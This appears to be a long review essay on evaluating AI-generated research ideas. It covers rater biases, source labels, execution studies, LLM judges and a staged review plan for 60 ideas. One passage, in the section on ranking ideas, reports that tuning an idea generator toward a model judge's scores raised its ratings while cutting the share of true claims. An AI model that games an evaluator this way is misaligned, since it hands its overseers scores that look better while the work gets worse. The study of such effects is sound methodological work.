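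Authors who judge hypotheses about their own papers have a stake in the answer. A hypothesis that competes with the author's own may imply that the paper is wrong, and one that resembles it is flattering. Each author also judged hypotheses about a different paper, so only one person rated most of the hypotheses, and nobody can calculate how reliable the ratings are.

Authors are probably the right judges of whether an idea is feasible or already known, and of whether they want to pursue it, but they are poor judges of whether it improves on their own. Asking a researcher who wrote a closely related paper to rate the same hypotheses would help to explain why authors prefer hypotheses that resemble their own. If this second researcher also preferred the hypotheses closest to the original author's, those hypotheses were probably better. If the researcher instead preferred those closest to his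 or her own work, attachment or familiarity would be the better explanation. Bao and colleagues recommend blinded comparisons with independent experts.

### SciMuse and scientific interest

In a second large study, *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (PNAS, November 2026), Gu and Krenn asked a simpler question, which was how interesting scientists found projects proposed by a system called SciMuse. The participants were 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation. SciMuse has GPT-4 write a joint project for two scientists based on their recent papers. For two-thirds of the projects, it also gave GPT-4 a pair of concepts from a map of topics that Gu and Krenn built from 58 million papers. One of the two scientists then rated the project from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting") without learning who the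 other was.

The group leaders rated 4,451 ideas, with an average score of 2.40. The most common score was 1, given to 37% of ideas, and about a quarter got a 4 or 5. Each person had 48 ideas to rate, and scores fell by only about 0.18 points from the first to the last, so tiredness seems to have had little effect. But 16% of the ratings are missing, mostly from later in the list. If bored raters gave up, the remaining scores would understate the decline.

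As in the survey of preprint authors, raters preferred ideas close to their own field. Their interest fell as the other scientist's field got further from theirs, with a correlation of −0.22 across individual ideas. Gu and Krenn say they cannot tell whether raters disliked combinations of distant fields or just liked their own. The correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how the ideas ranked. A chart in the paper shows a much closer relationship, with 73% of the variation explained, because it plots averages of about 60 ideas each, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual ratings.

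Gu and Krenn define interest as enough curiosity to give an idea further thought, and they don't equate it with quality. They note that an idea can be important but obvious, or interesting but impractical. A low score may also reflect a poor match between the expert and the topic more than a weakness in the idea. A physicist might give 1 to a project on medieval trade that a historian would be eager to start. Gu and Krenn showed each idea to only one person, so there is no second score to compare.

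They argue that the ratings reflect "systematic preferences rather than arbitrary noise", because a computer could predict them better than chance. That is right, but bias and taste are also systematic. One of their prediction programs used only data on how the two concepts behind each idea were connected in the map of topics, without the text of the idea. Given one idea rated 4 or 5 and one rated lower, it picked the higher-rated idea 63% of the time. GPT-4o, which read the text, did so 67% of the time. So a good part of what anyone could predict about a rating depended on the choice of topic and not on the idea the language model developed from it.

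Asking scientists how interesting they find an idea makes sense for deciding what each of them should read next, but their answers are a poor basis for a shared ranking unless several people from the relevant field rate each idea.

### Knowing where an idea came from

The preprint authors knew that a model had written every hypothesis. This doesn't affect comparisons between the hypotheses much, but it could have raised or lowered all the scores. To measure that effect, researchers have to show people the same text under different labels.

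*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke with German academic theses. Readers preferred texts labelled "human" to identical texts labelled "AI", even when the label was false. Without labels, both experts and non-experts struggled to tell human texts from AI texts and often rated them about equally good. *LLM or Human?* (2026), which tests labels on scientific abstracts, lists similar results from other areas. In one earlier study, people preferred answers written by AI until they learned the source, and in 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people had less trust in those who admitted to using AI.

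Hazra and colleagues asked researchers to edit an abstract for an imaginary conference and told only some of them whether a person or a model had written it. Other experts, who did not know the source, then accepted or rejected the edited versions. Their decisions did not depend on who had written the original. Editors who didn't know the source changed the human abstracts more than the AI ones, partly because they found the AI text more readable, but this difference disappeared among editors who knew. This supports blind review, though only for abstracts that a person had already revised.

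According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), when abstracts had no label stating their source, readers speculated about who had written them instead of judging their quality. Among labelled abstracts, those written by a model alone scored lowest for quality and trust, and those written by a person and edited by a model scored highest for clarity. These scores reflect both the label and the writing, so they are weaker evidence of bias than an experiment using identical texts with different labels.

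Blinding reduces bias only to the extent that reviewers can't tell which ideas came from AI. In the physics study by Liu and colleagues, reviewers recognised 79% of the AI plans and mistook 28% of the human plans for AI. If reviewers took one point off every plan they believed was AI-written, the AI plans would lose 0.79 points on average and the human plans 0.28. The difference of 0.51 points is about half the bias there would be without blinding. If reviewers were only guessing, as in Si and colleagues' trial with rewritten proposals, both groups would lose the same amount and the comparison would be fair. Organisers can ask reviewers to guess the source after scoring, which shows how much of the problem remains without prompting them to think about the source while they score.

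Gu and Krenn also ran a small blind comparison between ideas from doctoral students and ideas from GPT-5.2. Seven students wrote 148 ideas for six of the group leaders, with ten minutes for each and no internet. The students' ideas averaged 2.47 for interest, and GPT-5.2's averaged 2.58. The gap has a standard error of about 0.16, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of a quarter of a point in either direction.

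Organisers don't need to tell raters which proposals a model wrote, even though the source can be useful evidence. If models often cite datasets that don't exist, a rater who knows that a model wrote the proposal will check the dataset, but organisers can get the same benefit by asking raters to check every dataset. And if organisers have good evidence that AI ideas tend to disappoint, they can subtract a fixed amount from those ideas' final scores, which is fairer than letting each rater decide how much to deduct.

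Using a model judge would not remove the problem. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers did not mark papers down when a statement said that AI had assisted the authors, but all of them did when it said that AI had done all the work.

None of these experiments changed the label on a research idea. An organiser could take some proposals by people and some by models, and tell a random half of each proposal's raters that a person wrote it and the other half that a model did. This design is simple but needs many ratings. Si and colleagues' overall scores had a variance of about 3.2. An organiser would need about 16 × 3.2/0.5², or 205, independent ratings under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect against that much variation. The total of 410 is more than the 298 reviews in their whole study.

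## Whether high ratings predict good research

A panel could agree on every idea, ignore labels and length, and still pick ideas that fail. The last assumption behind using a small panel is that its ranking tracks how well the research turns out. To test this, researchers need ideas that have been both rated and carried out, and a way to judge which turned out well.

### Four ways to measure success

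The most direct measure of a research idea is the result of the experiment. If a proposed method is meant to reduce factual errors, a researcher can compare its error count with those of existing methods. But *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that such experiments require substantial resources and that their results depend on both the quality of the idea and the skill of whoever implements it. A programming mistake can make a good idea look useless. A good result also doesn't make an idea important, since a method may win by two points on an unimportant test.

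Reviews of the finished paper cover importance and rigour as well as results. But they are also expert opinions, so they may share the panel's biases. They can also be unreliable: a single NeurIPS reviewer's scores have a reliability of only about 0.31.

Acceptance by a journal or conference reduces those reviews to a yes or no, and it depends heavily on execution. *Merit or networks?* (2026) scores economics papers separately for idea quality and execution. Of the papers in the lowest tier on both, 12% reached a top field journal or better. The share was 24% one tier up in idea quality and 32% one tier up in execution. Checking ratings of ideas against acceptance therefore largely measures execution, which the raters never saw.

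Citations show whether other researchers used the work. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats them as the research community's verdict, and compares only papers from the same field and year because older papers and papers in busier fields collect more. A popular topic can still raise a paper's count. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly picks the more cited of two papers, partly by reasoning that optimisation algorithms stay relevant longer than methods for making training data. That is a sensible forecast about topics, but it doesn't depend on whether either method worked. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) raises a similar objection to a benchmark that estimates an idea's feasibility from the citations of related papers, since those citations are evidence about the related papers rather than about the idea.

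These outcomes exist only for ideas that someone carried out, so the cleanest test is to choose which ideas to carry out without using their ratings.

### Carrying out 43 rated ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took 43 proposals from their 2024 study, 19 written by people and 24 by the AI system, and had a different researcher carry out each one. The researchers named their preferred topics and were randomly assigned a proposal from them, so they couldn't choose the ideas that looked best. Neither they nor the later reviewers knew which proposals came from a model.

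Each researcher had three months to run the proposed experiments and write a paper of at least four pages, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as datasets, but not the method. 58 reviewers then read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project. Researchers were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 per review, so testing an idea cost about $2,900 before computing costs, roughly fifty times as much as having it rated.

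One human proposal was to make a chatbot behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge, using separate copies of a model to sort the questions, answer them, deflect them and check the answers. Nobody could tell from the proposal how well this would work. In the finished paper, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity hazards fell from 49.5% to 24.6%, about chance level, while accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%. Even so, reviewers gave the paper an average overall score of 5.3, below the 6 that indicates a paper is just good enough for a major conference.

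These are the average scores out of 10 before and after execution:

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| How much further the AI ideas fell | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.83 | 1.35 |

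The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures but ended up lower on all four. Each score fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas.

The final scores are less conclusive. If each idea counts once, chance could explain the human ideas' lead after execution on any of the four scores. If every review counts separately, the lead is significant on every score except novelty, but this exaggerates the evidence, for the reasons given earlier. Si and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that human and AI ideas would differ in their final scores, and they acknowledge that they could not confirm it. The study provides good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead but only weak evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

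### What reviewers noticed afterwards

Before execution, reviewers often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote of an AI-generated proposal for reducing bias, "This is pretty hard to predict", and added that it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After execution, nearly all reviewers discussed the results. One gave the AI-generated idea "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low overall score because it hardly improved on prompting a model to be empathetic.

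Reviewers also objected that one project didn't use the same metrics as earlier work, that another compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, and that a third needed too much computing. A careful reader could have found many such faults in the proposals, but the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked weak comparisons and heavy computing needs. Reviewers may find it easier to question a comparison when they can see numerical results.

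The ratings were wrong partly because reviewers could not have known that a method would fail, and better instructions would not have helped much with that. Reviewers also overlooked missing comparisons that they could have noticed. A rubric that told them to look for these might well have lowered the scores before anyone spent 100 hours on the idea.

### Whether something else caused the fall

The first alternative explanation is regression to the mean. Extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, because the luck that helped produce them doesn't repeat. A laboratory that carries out only its ten top-rated ideas should expect some disappointment even if its panel is good.

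Assigning ideas at random avoids the usual form of regression to the mean, but a sample of 24 can still score unusually high by chance. The AI ideas in this sample had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the system's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.47 in the full 2024 study. The human ideas had scored 4.83, against 5.13 in the full study. If chance explains both differences, new reviewers scoring the same proposals would have narrowed the gap by about 0.8 points without anyone running an experiment, which is a large part of the 1.83-point difference in how far the two groups' scores fell. The same calculation gives about 0.6 points for excitement and for the overall score, but less than 0.1 for novelty. Regression to the mean probably made the fall look bigger than it was, but it doesn't explain all of it.

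The researchers who carried out the ideas may also have made them worse. They made an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each AI idea. Most were improvements, such as newer models and stronger comparisons, though one researcher had to drop a dataset that didn't exist. The most harmful change was replacing human judges of the models' answers with automatic scoring to save time and money, which happened to six AI ideas and no human ones. For one of the six, the plan to recruit native speakers had been a major reason for its high excitement scores, and a later reviewer complained that this was missing. But when Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the AI scores still fell, and by slightly more.

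Unequal effort is harder to rule out as an explanation. Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea. But they knew the AI topics slightly better, and reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality, so there is no clear sign that the AI ideas got worse treatment. A third of the 66 people who started dropped out. One had an idea too vague to carry out, and the others gave personal reasons. If some of them actually left because their ideas seemed hopeless, the completed projects are no longer a random sample.

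Finally, reviewing a paper is a different task from reviewing a proposal. Reviewers had to predict "effectiveness" in the first round, but could judge it from the results in the second. The second group of reviewers may also have been stricter, and they could count papers published up to December 2024 as earlier work.

The comparison with human ideas answers most of this objection. A stricter panel, a newer literature, or researchers' lack of enthusiasm for other people's ideas should lower human scores too, yet the human ideas kept almost the same novelty, excitement and effectiveness scores. Their overall score fell by 0.63, which may be roughly the effect of the harsher task, and the AI ideas fell by three times as much. The comparison can't rule out causes that affect only one group, such as unequal effort or chance in which ideas were selected. It also can't show whether the AI ideas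 were worse than they looked or called for experiments that no one could afford to run, and these two explanations matter equally to an organiser.

### Predicting the outcome of individual ideas

An organiser could correct for a fall that affects all AI ideas by deducting a fixed amount. This would be enough if the highest-rated AI ideas still made the best papers, and likewise for the human ideas. Si and colleagues therefore also report the correlation between the scores before and after execution within each group:

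| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

These results are close to what we would expect if the ratings were unrelated to the outcome, but the groups are small. Combining the groups gives a correlation of about 0.02 for the overall score, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.30 to 0.33.

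Noise in both sets of scores would also hide a real relationship. A single rater's overall score in the 2024 study had a reliability of about 0.08, so the average of two or three raters has a correlation of only about 0.41 with the underlying expert opinion. The corresponding correlation for four or five reviewers of a paper is about 0.81, assuming the level of reliability found at NeurIPS. Even if expert opinion of an idea matched the quality of the paper perfectly, the observed correlation would be around 0.41 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is at the top of the interval.

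The study tested the kind of panel people can afford, with two or three raters per idea, and found no sign that a higher score meant a better paper. A much larger panel might have predicted the outcomes, so the study can't show that experts' opinions are worthless.

### Novelty and the missing literature search

The AI ideas lost a point for novelty after the experiments, even though it seems that running an experiment shouldn't change how new an idea is. One possible reason is that the first reviewers hadn't found the earlier work.

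*All That Glitters is Not Novel* shows how much a search for plagiarism can change the assessment of a research idea. Gupta and Pruthi had 13 experts examine 50 documents written by language models. Of these, 36 were new proposals from the AI system used in the 2024 study, on 12 topics that the experts knew well. The other 14 came from earlier papers, which had published them as examples of what such systems can do. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method matched a part of one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three papers without credit.

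Whenever an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier papers' authors to check. The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors for another 6 documents that got a 4 or 5. Including these would bring the total to 36%.

One confirmed case was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a published example from the 2024 study. The proposal would measure a model's uncertainty by building a "resonance graph" of its answers. An earlier paper had used the same method under the name "weighted adjacency matrix", and the other steps matched too. A reviewer who searched for the proposal's own terms would probably have missed the earlier paper.

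Telling people to look for copying makes them more likely to report it. The published figures imply that authors answered about 18 accusations and lowered the scores of 6 to 3 or less, so a third did not hold up. These authors had an incentive to confirm cases, since doing so gave them credit for the idea. Without human proposals for comparison, the 24% is best read as the share of AI documents in which a determined expert can find serious overlap, not as the amount of copying that a model adds.

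Automatic checks don't reliably detect copied proposals. The system that wrote the proposals had a filter that searched for similar papers, but it removed only about 1% of the proposals. Gupta and Pruthi also made deliberate copies of 480 papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% of the copies when given the original paper, but only 51% when it had to find the original with a search engine.

A low novelty score is strong evidence that an idea is not new if the reviewer names an earlier paper that contains it, because anyone can read that paper and check. The reliability of a high score depends on how thoroughly earlier work was searched.

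### Guessing which method will work

Even if experts can't predict how good a paper will be, they might be able to predict which of two methods will perform better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of methods whose results were already known. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, so they had been tested under the same conditions, and their descriptions left out the results. Each pair had been compared on at least three benchmarks, and the correct answer was the method that had done better on most of them.

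Twenty-five researchers in language processing judged 45 pairs, with five people per pair and about nine minutes for each judgement. Most had published on the topic they were judging. The majority verdict was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Choosing the most accurate person on each topic raises this to 60.0%, but that person could not have been identified in advance.

With only 45 pairs, the true accuracy of such majorities could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. They may be slightly better than chance, but they are unlikely to be highly accurate.

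Wen and colleagues also report that the average expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, and compare this to agreement between NeurIPS committees. This comparison overstates how much the experts agreed, because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority. Five people tossing coins would side with their own majority 69% of the time. Any two of these experts probably agreed on between 55% and 63% of the pairs of ideas, so the experts were unreliable as well as inaccurate.

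Experts in other fields can agree with one another and still be wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 practitioners to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows visitors two versions of a web page to find out which works better. The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, yet their agreement was high (average kappa 0.53). A majority vote of all 15 was right on 24 of 50 tests. They had apparently learned the same mistaken rules about what works.

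People predict some research outcomes more accurately. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people correctly answered 73.0% of yes-or-no questions about advances in AI research. According to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, 171 neuroscientists picked the real result of a study 63.4% of the time. These questions differ from choosing between two untested methods. A forecaster can often judge whether a field is likely to reach a milestone without knowing which method will get it there.

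*IdeaReward* (2026) reports the most favourable figure. Two annotators read short anonymous descriptions of ideas taken from finished papers, and in 84.5% of 200 cases they preferred the idea whose paper had the better conference outcome or more citations. Half of the cases required picking the best of four ideas, so random guessing would have scored much lower.

Two features of the test may have made the outcomes easier to predict. The descriptions come from papers whose authors knew what had worked and could leave out whatever had failed, while a real proposal includes the parts that will fail. The outcomes also largely reflect other experts' opinions, since conference reviewers and researchers who cite a paper respond to much the same qualities as the annotators do. In Wen and colleagues' study, the correct answer depended on benchmark results, and the experts did no better than chance.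 One explanation that fits both results is that experts are better at predicting what their colleagues will like than what will work.

Wen and colleagues trained a language model that got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. On 33 comparisons between ideas carried out for Si and colleagues' study, it was right 63.6% of the time, though chance alone could produce that. Descriptions of methods evidently contain some information about which method will win, but the experts didn't use it. Wen and colleagues suggest that ideas with complicated mathematics often misled the experts.

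### Newer tests with automated experiments

The ideas in the execution study came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the size of the fall shouldn't be applied to current systems. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts designed experiments on eight AI research problems, and the same AI agent wrote all the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the same results as the best human attempts in less than half the computing time. However, the models and experts could learn from each experiment before planning the next, which the author of a one-off proposal cannot do.

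AI agents also make it easier to carry out ideas regardless of their ratings. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that implements hundreds of ideas in parallel. In *rTaste* (2026), six models proposed small experiments, forecast whether each would succeed and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, including the lowest-ranked ones. Attempting every experiment is the right way to test a ranking, but the study has no human raters.

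*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether human ratings predict good research. It compares ideas from leading language models with those from a new method that looks for unusual but coherent combinations of existing research ideas. People rated some of the ideas blind, and an automated system also carried out research and wrote reports, which judges compared blind. The new method's ideas only matched the strongest competitor's average human rating, but judges preferred its reports. Raters may have missed a real difference between the ideas, or the automated system may have handled one kind of idea better. Averages for whole methods also can't show whether the highest-rated ideas led to the best reports.

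### What experts can judge before the experiment

The evidence against the fourth premise is strongest when raters forecast success and much weaker when they judge criteria they can check against the proposal or existing work.

| Criterion | Can experts judge it before execution? |
|---|---|
| Logic | Yes, if the proposal describes the method and comparisons clearly |
| Correctness | Partly; they can check datasets and earlier findings, but some assumptions need a test |
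| Detail | Yes |
| Novelty | Only after a search, which can disprove novelty but never fully prove it |
| Feasibility | Partly; they can spot obvious obstacles but may miss the cost of the work |
| Significance | Only on the assumption that the study gives a clear answer |
| Likely success | Not reliably |
| Excitement | Only as a report of the rater's own interest |

*LitPivot* (2026) had expert raters score ideas only on how well they used the relevant literature, on the grounds that judging feasibility or impact takes long-term execution. This is too cautious about feasibility, because raters can spot some problems without running the experiment, such as a dataset that doesn't exist or a student who can't pay dozens of native speakers.

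Asking reviewers how exciting a project would be is an unreliable way to measure its significance, because some assume that it will succeed and others allow for the chance that it won't. The same score can therefore mean different things. An organiser could instead ask how much a positive result would matter, then how much a negative one would. An idea that would be worth having either way is a safer choice, because reviewers can see its value without predicting the result.

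## Assessing many ideas on a limited budget

Experts can check a proposal's logic and many of its factual claims before anyone runs the experiment, but this takes time. At 32 minutes per review, reviewing 60 ideas four times each would take 128 hours. An organiser with less time can give part of the work to a language model, or have reviewers look briefly at every idea and review only the best few at length.

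### How well model judges match experts

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on TASTE. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The lowest score was about 41%. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models had guessed at random, the best would have scored about 60% too. However, luck less easily explains why Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

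Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the models that shifted most still tended to do worse. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question it was written for, against the rubric's instructions. When they removed the question from the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. That is only about three pairs, but removing the question costs nothing.

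Chen and colleagues tested 14 models on the votes from Ideation Arena and got higher scores. The last row of this table is calculated from the arena's ratings, assuming the usual 400-point scale.

| | Overall quality | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Median of the 14 judges | 64.5% | 57.9% |
| Best judge (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Always picking the higher-rated system's proposal | about 73% | about 67% |

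The best judge did no better than someone who knew only which system wrote each proposal. Some systems in the arena wrote detailed plans and others wrote something closer to an abstract, so a judge could do well by telling the two apart. That doesn't help an organiser whose 60 ideas all come from one system. The TASTE proposals all came from one system, which is probably a large part of why models did so much worse on them.

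The model judges did worst on feasibility, partly because the systems differed less on it. But the typical judge also fell further short of the last row on feasibility than on overall quality. Like the experts, the model judges tended to prefer longer proposals. Between systems of similar standing, they picked the longer proposal in 51% to 62% of decisions, depending on the criterion, compared with 53% to 59% for the experts.

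Bao and colleagues had three models from 2025 score hypotheses with the same rubric that the scientists in their survey used. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any criterion. Noise in the scientists' ratings limits how high these correlations could be. If one scientist's rating is as noisy as one reviewer's novelty score in the 2024 Stanford study, even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.48.

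The more serious problem is that the models put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, while the scientists gave weak ones low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. Scores that are almost all 6 or 7 are little use for cutting 60 ideas to 30. When the models had to choose the more novel, feasible or probable of two hypotheses, they agreed with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, and their choices shifted when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning.

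The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own; Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them 6.67 and 4.36, respectively. These ratings could be correct, since no scientist rated both kinds, but nobody should rely on such models to compare human ideas with AI ones.

Bao and colleagues improved the predictions of a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, by training it on their scientists' ratings. In biology, the trained model correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. They point out that all three figures exceed the 61% agreement between reviewers of the same conference papers, though the comparison is loose because those reviewers were judging papers rather than hypotheses. Few organisers have 25,000 sets of ratings to train on. A model trained this way would also learn the scientists'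 biases, such as any tendency to overrate ideas like their own.

### When the wording decides the verdict

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities tested whether language models can judge novelty, which might seem the easiest criterion to delegate because a model has seen far more papers than any rater. They paired highly rated ICLR submissions that reviewers had praised as original with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt from the name of a research area. They assumed that the generated idea was always the less novel one. A computer science professor judged 30 of the pairs blind, mostly ones that a strong model had got wrong, and found the generated idea less novel in all 30.

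One version of the instructions asked which of two ideas was novel. Another added that reviewers at a top conference had found one novel and the other not. That addition raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, even if some of the generated ideas were more novel than assumed.

Giving the judges five abstracts of related work helped some and misled others. One judge had agreed with the reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel, but after receiving papers that presented each concept separately, it rejected the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". A newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, could search the literature without limit, but it scored 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts and cost ten times as much.

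When Claude Opus 4.6 judged ideas one at a time, it scored about 89 out of 100 on a measure that balances false positives and false negatives, so it might be able to filter out clearly unoriginal ideas. But the test compared some of the most original papers at a major conference with a model's first attempts. The differences within a batch of 60 generated ideas will usually be much smaller.

A model's sensible explanation is not a reliable sign that its verdict is right. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested models on 1,381 research ideas and found that the models gave reasons much like the experts' but reached different verdicts. Models may also give an idea a higher score because its author claims it is novel. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 journal articles and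 found that ChatGPT gave higher scores, especially for originality, to abstracts that claimed novelty. They note that those articles may really have been more original. Still, an organiser loses nothing by deleting such claims from every proposal before anyone rates it.

### Reviewing a draft and ranking ideas

AI does much better at reviewing drafts. In King and Worthington's experiment, judges ranked the AI review above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect of the review. The human reviewers had done careful work, since 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the review they had received as high or very high quality. At the AAAI-26 conference, which added an AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers, participants preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy and research suggestions, according to the peer-review newsletter Scalene. However, King and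 Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

These results don't contradict the poor results on research ideas, because the tasks are different. King and Worthington's reviewers commented on drafts that authors had not yet sent to a journal. They were asked to be comprehensive and help the author revise, and not to focus on whether the paper met a particular journal's standard. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, also separates these tasks, arguing that AI may do as well as people at improving papers, but that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor with human reviewers.

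A list of faults can help a proposal's authors without showing whether the proposal is better than another. If a model finds five real faults in one proposal and two in another, the five may be missing details that take ten minutes to add, while one of the two may be a false premise that ruins the study. To rank the proposals, someone has to weigh the faults against each other and against the value of answering the research question. Mistakes also matter more in a ranking than in written comments. An author can check a wrong comment against the draft and ignore it, but if a model wrongly ranks an idea 45th out of 60, the idea is dropped and nobody discovers the mistake. A ranking is also useless if the model gives every idea a 7, although this habit doesn't harm a written review.

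People are unreliable at ranking ideas too, but they should still do it for now, partly because those who will spend months on an idea are entitled to a say in choosing it. An idea generator can also learn to produce whatever a model judge scores highly.

In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had models propose claims about how the settings of a neural network interact, and checked every claim against complete tables of results. When they tuned the idea-writing procedure to earn higher ratings for novelty and quality from a model judge, the ratings rose but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. They tuned only one procedure this way, but the share fell with all three generating models and both sets of tables. Many idea-writing systems already use a model judge to pick their best output, so an organiser who applies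 a similar judge again may reward the same weaknesses twice.

### What to give to a model

Language models are more useful for preparing ideas for review than for ranking them. They can search for earlier work, group near-duplicates and list missing details, and a person can check each result in a few minutes.

When checking an idea against earlier work, it is better to ask a model narrow questions than to ask whether the idea is new. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave models 40 open research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers, making the questions sound partly answered. The models overstated what related papers had established, but recognised most of these overstatements when asked to check each paper's full text separately. Building the answers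 from those checks raised the share that plainly described the question as unstudied to 95%.

An organiser can ask the model for the three papers closest to each idea, then ask it whether each paper uses the same method for the same purpose. Raters should see the papers and the matching passages, but not the model's opinion of the idea's novelty.

A model should also group near-copies, and a person should confirm each group before merging it. The model can then check whether each proposal includes the data, the comparison, the measure of success and a result that would count against the idea. The organiser can have any gaps filled in before the experts start, as long as every proposal gets the same treatment.

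The evidence for these uses is mostly indirect, so testing the model first makes sense. An organiser could hide ten disguised copies of known papers in the batch, along with ten proposals that lack a comparison, and count how many the model finds.

### A plan for 60 ideas

The plan below is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It starts after the model has prepared the ideas and counts only the experts' time.

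| Round | Ideas | Raters per idea | Minutes per rater | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fatal faults | 60 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 2. Scoring and discussion | 30 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 3. Full review | 8 | 3 | 32 | 12.8 |
| Total | | | | 42.8 |

In round 1, the raters score each idea only on logic and correctness. They check whether the experiment could answer its question and whether it depends on a claim they know to be false. If they find a fatal flaw, they quote the sentence that contains it.

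The organiser should drop an idea at once only if both raters find a fatal fault. Suppose each rater wrongly condemns 10% of sound ideas and misses 30% of fatal faults, and their mistakes are independent. Letting either rater veto an idea would remove 19% of the sound ideas, compared with 1% if both have to agree. It would also let through fewer bad ideas, 9% instead of 51%. But a bad idea that gets through takes up only 40 minutes of expert time in round 2, where four more people can spot the fault. If more than 30 ideas survive, the organiser keeps those with the highest minimum score across the two criteria.

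In round 2, the same four people score all 30 ideas, so differences in strictness cancel out. They judge significance, novelty and feasibility, with the closest earlier papers at hand. Each rater first scores alone, spending about seven minutes per idea. They pool the remaining three minutes per idea for discussion in two separate pairs. The pairs should use this time for ideas near the cut-off and those whose scores differ most. Everyone then revises their scores privately. The whole round takes each person five hours.

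Round 3 should use new reviewers, because people who misread an idea once may well misread it again. The new reviewers search the literature, estimate the study's cost, and say how valuable a positive result and a negative result would each be.

At the rate Si and colleagues paid their reviewers, 43 hours would cost about $2,000 and 128 hours about $6,000. The plan therefore saves enough to carry out one more idea, which would take about $2,900 excluding computing costs. This is probably a better use of the money than longer reviews.

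### Where good ideas are lost

If a single rater is as reliable as the reviewers were on novelty in the Stanford study (0.23), the average of two raters correlates at about 0.61 with the underlying score, and the average of four at about 0.74. If raters are only as reliable as those reviewers' overall scores suggest (0.08), the correlations are 0.38 and 0.51.

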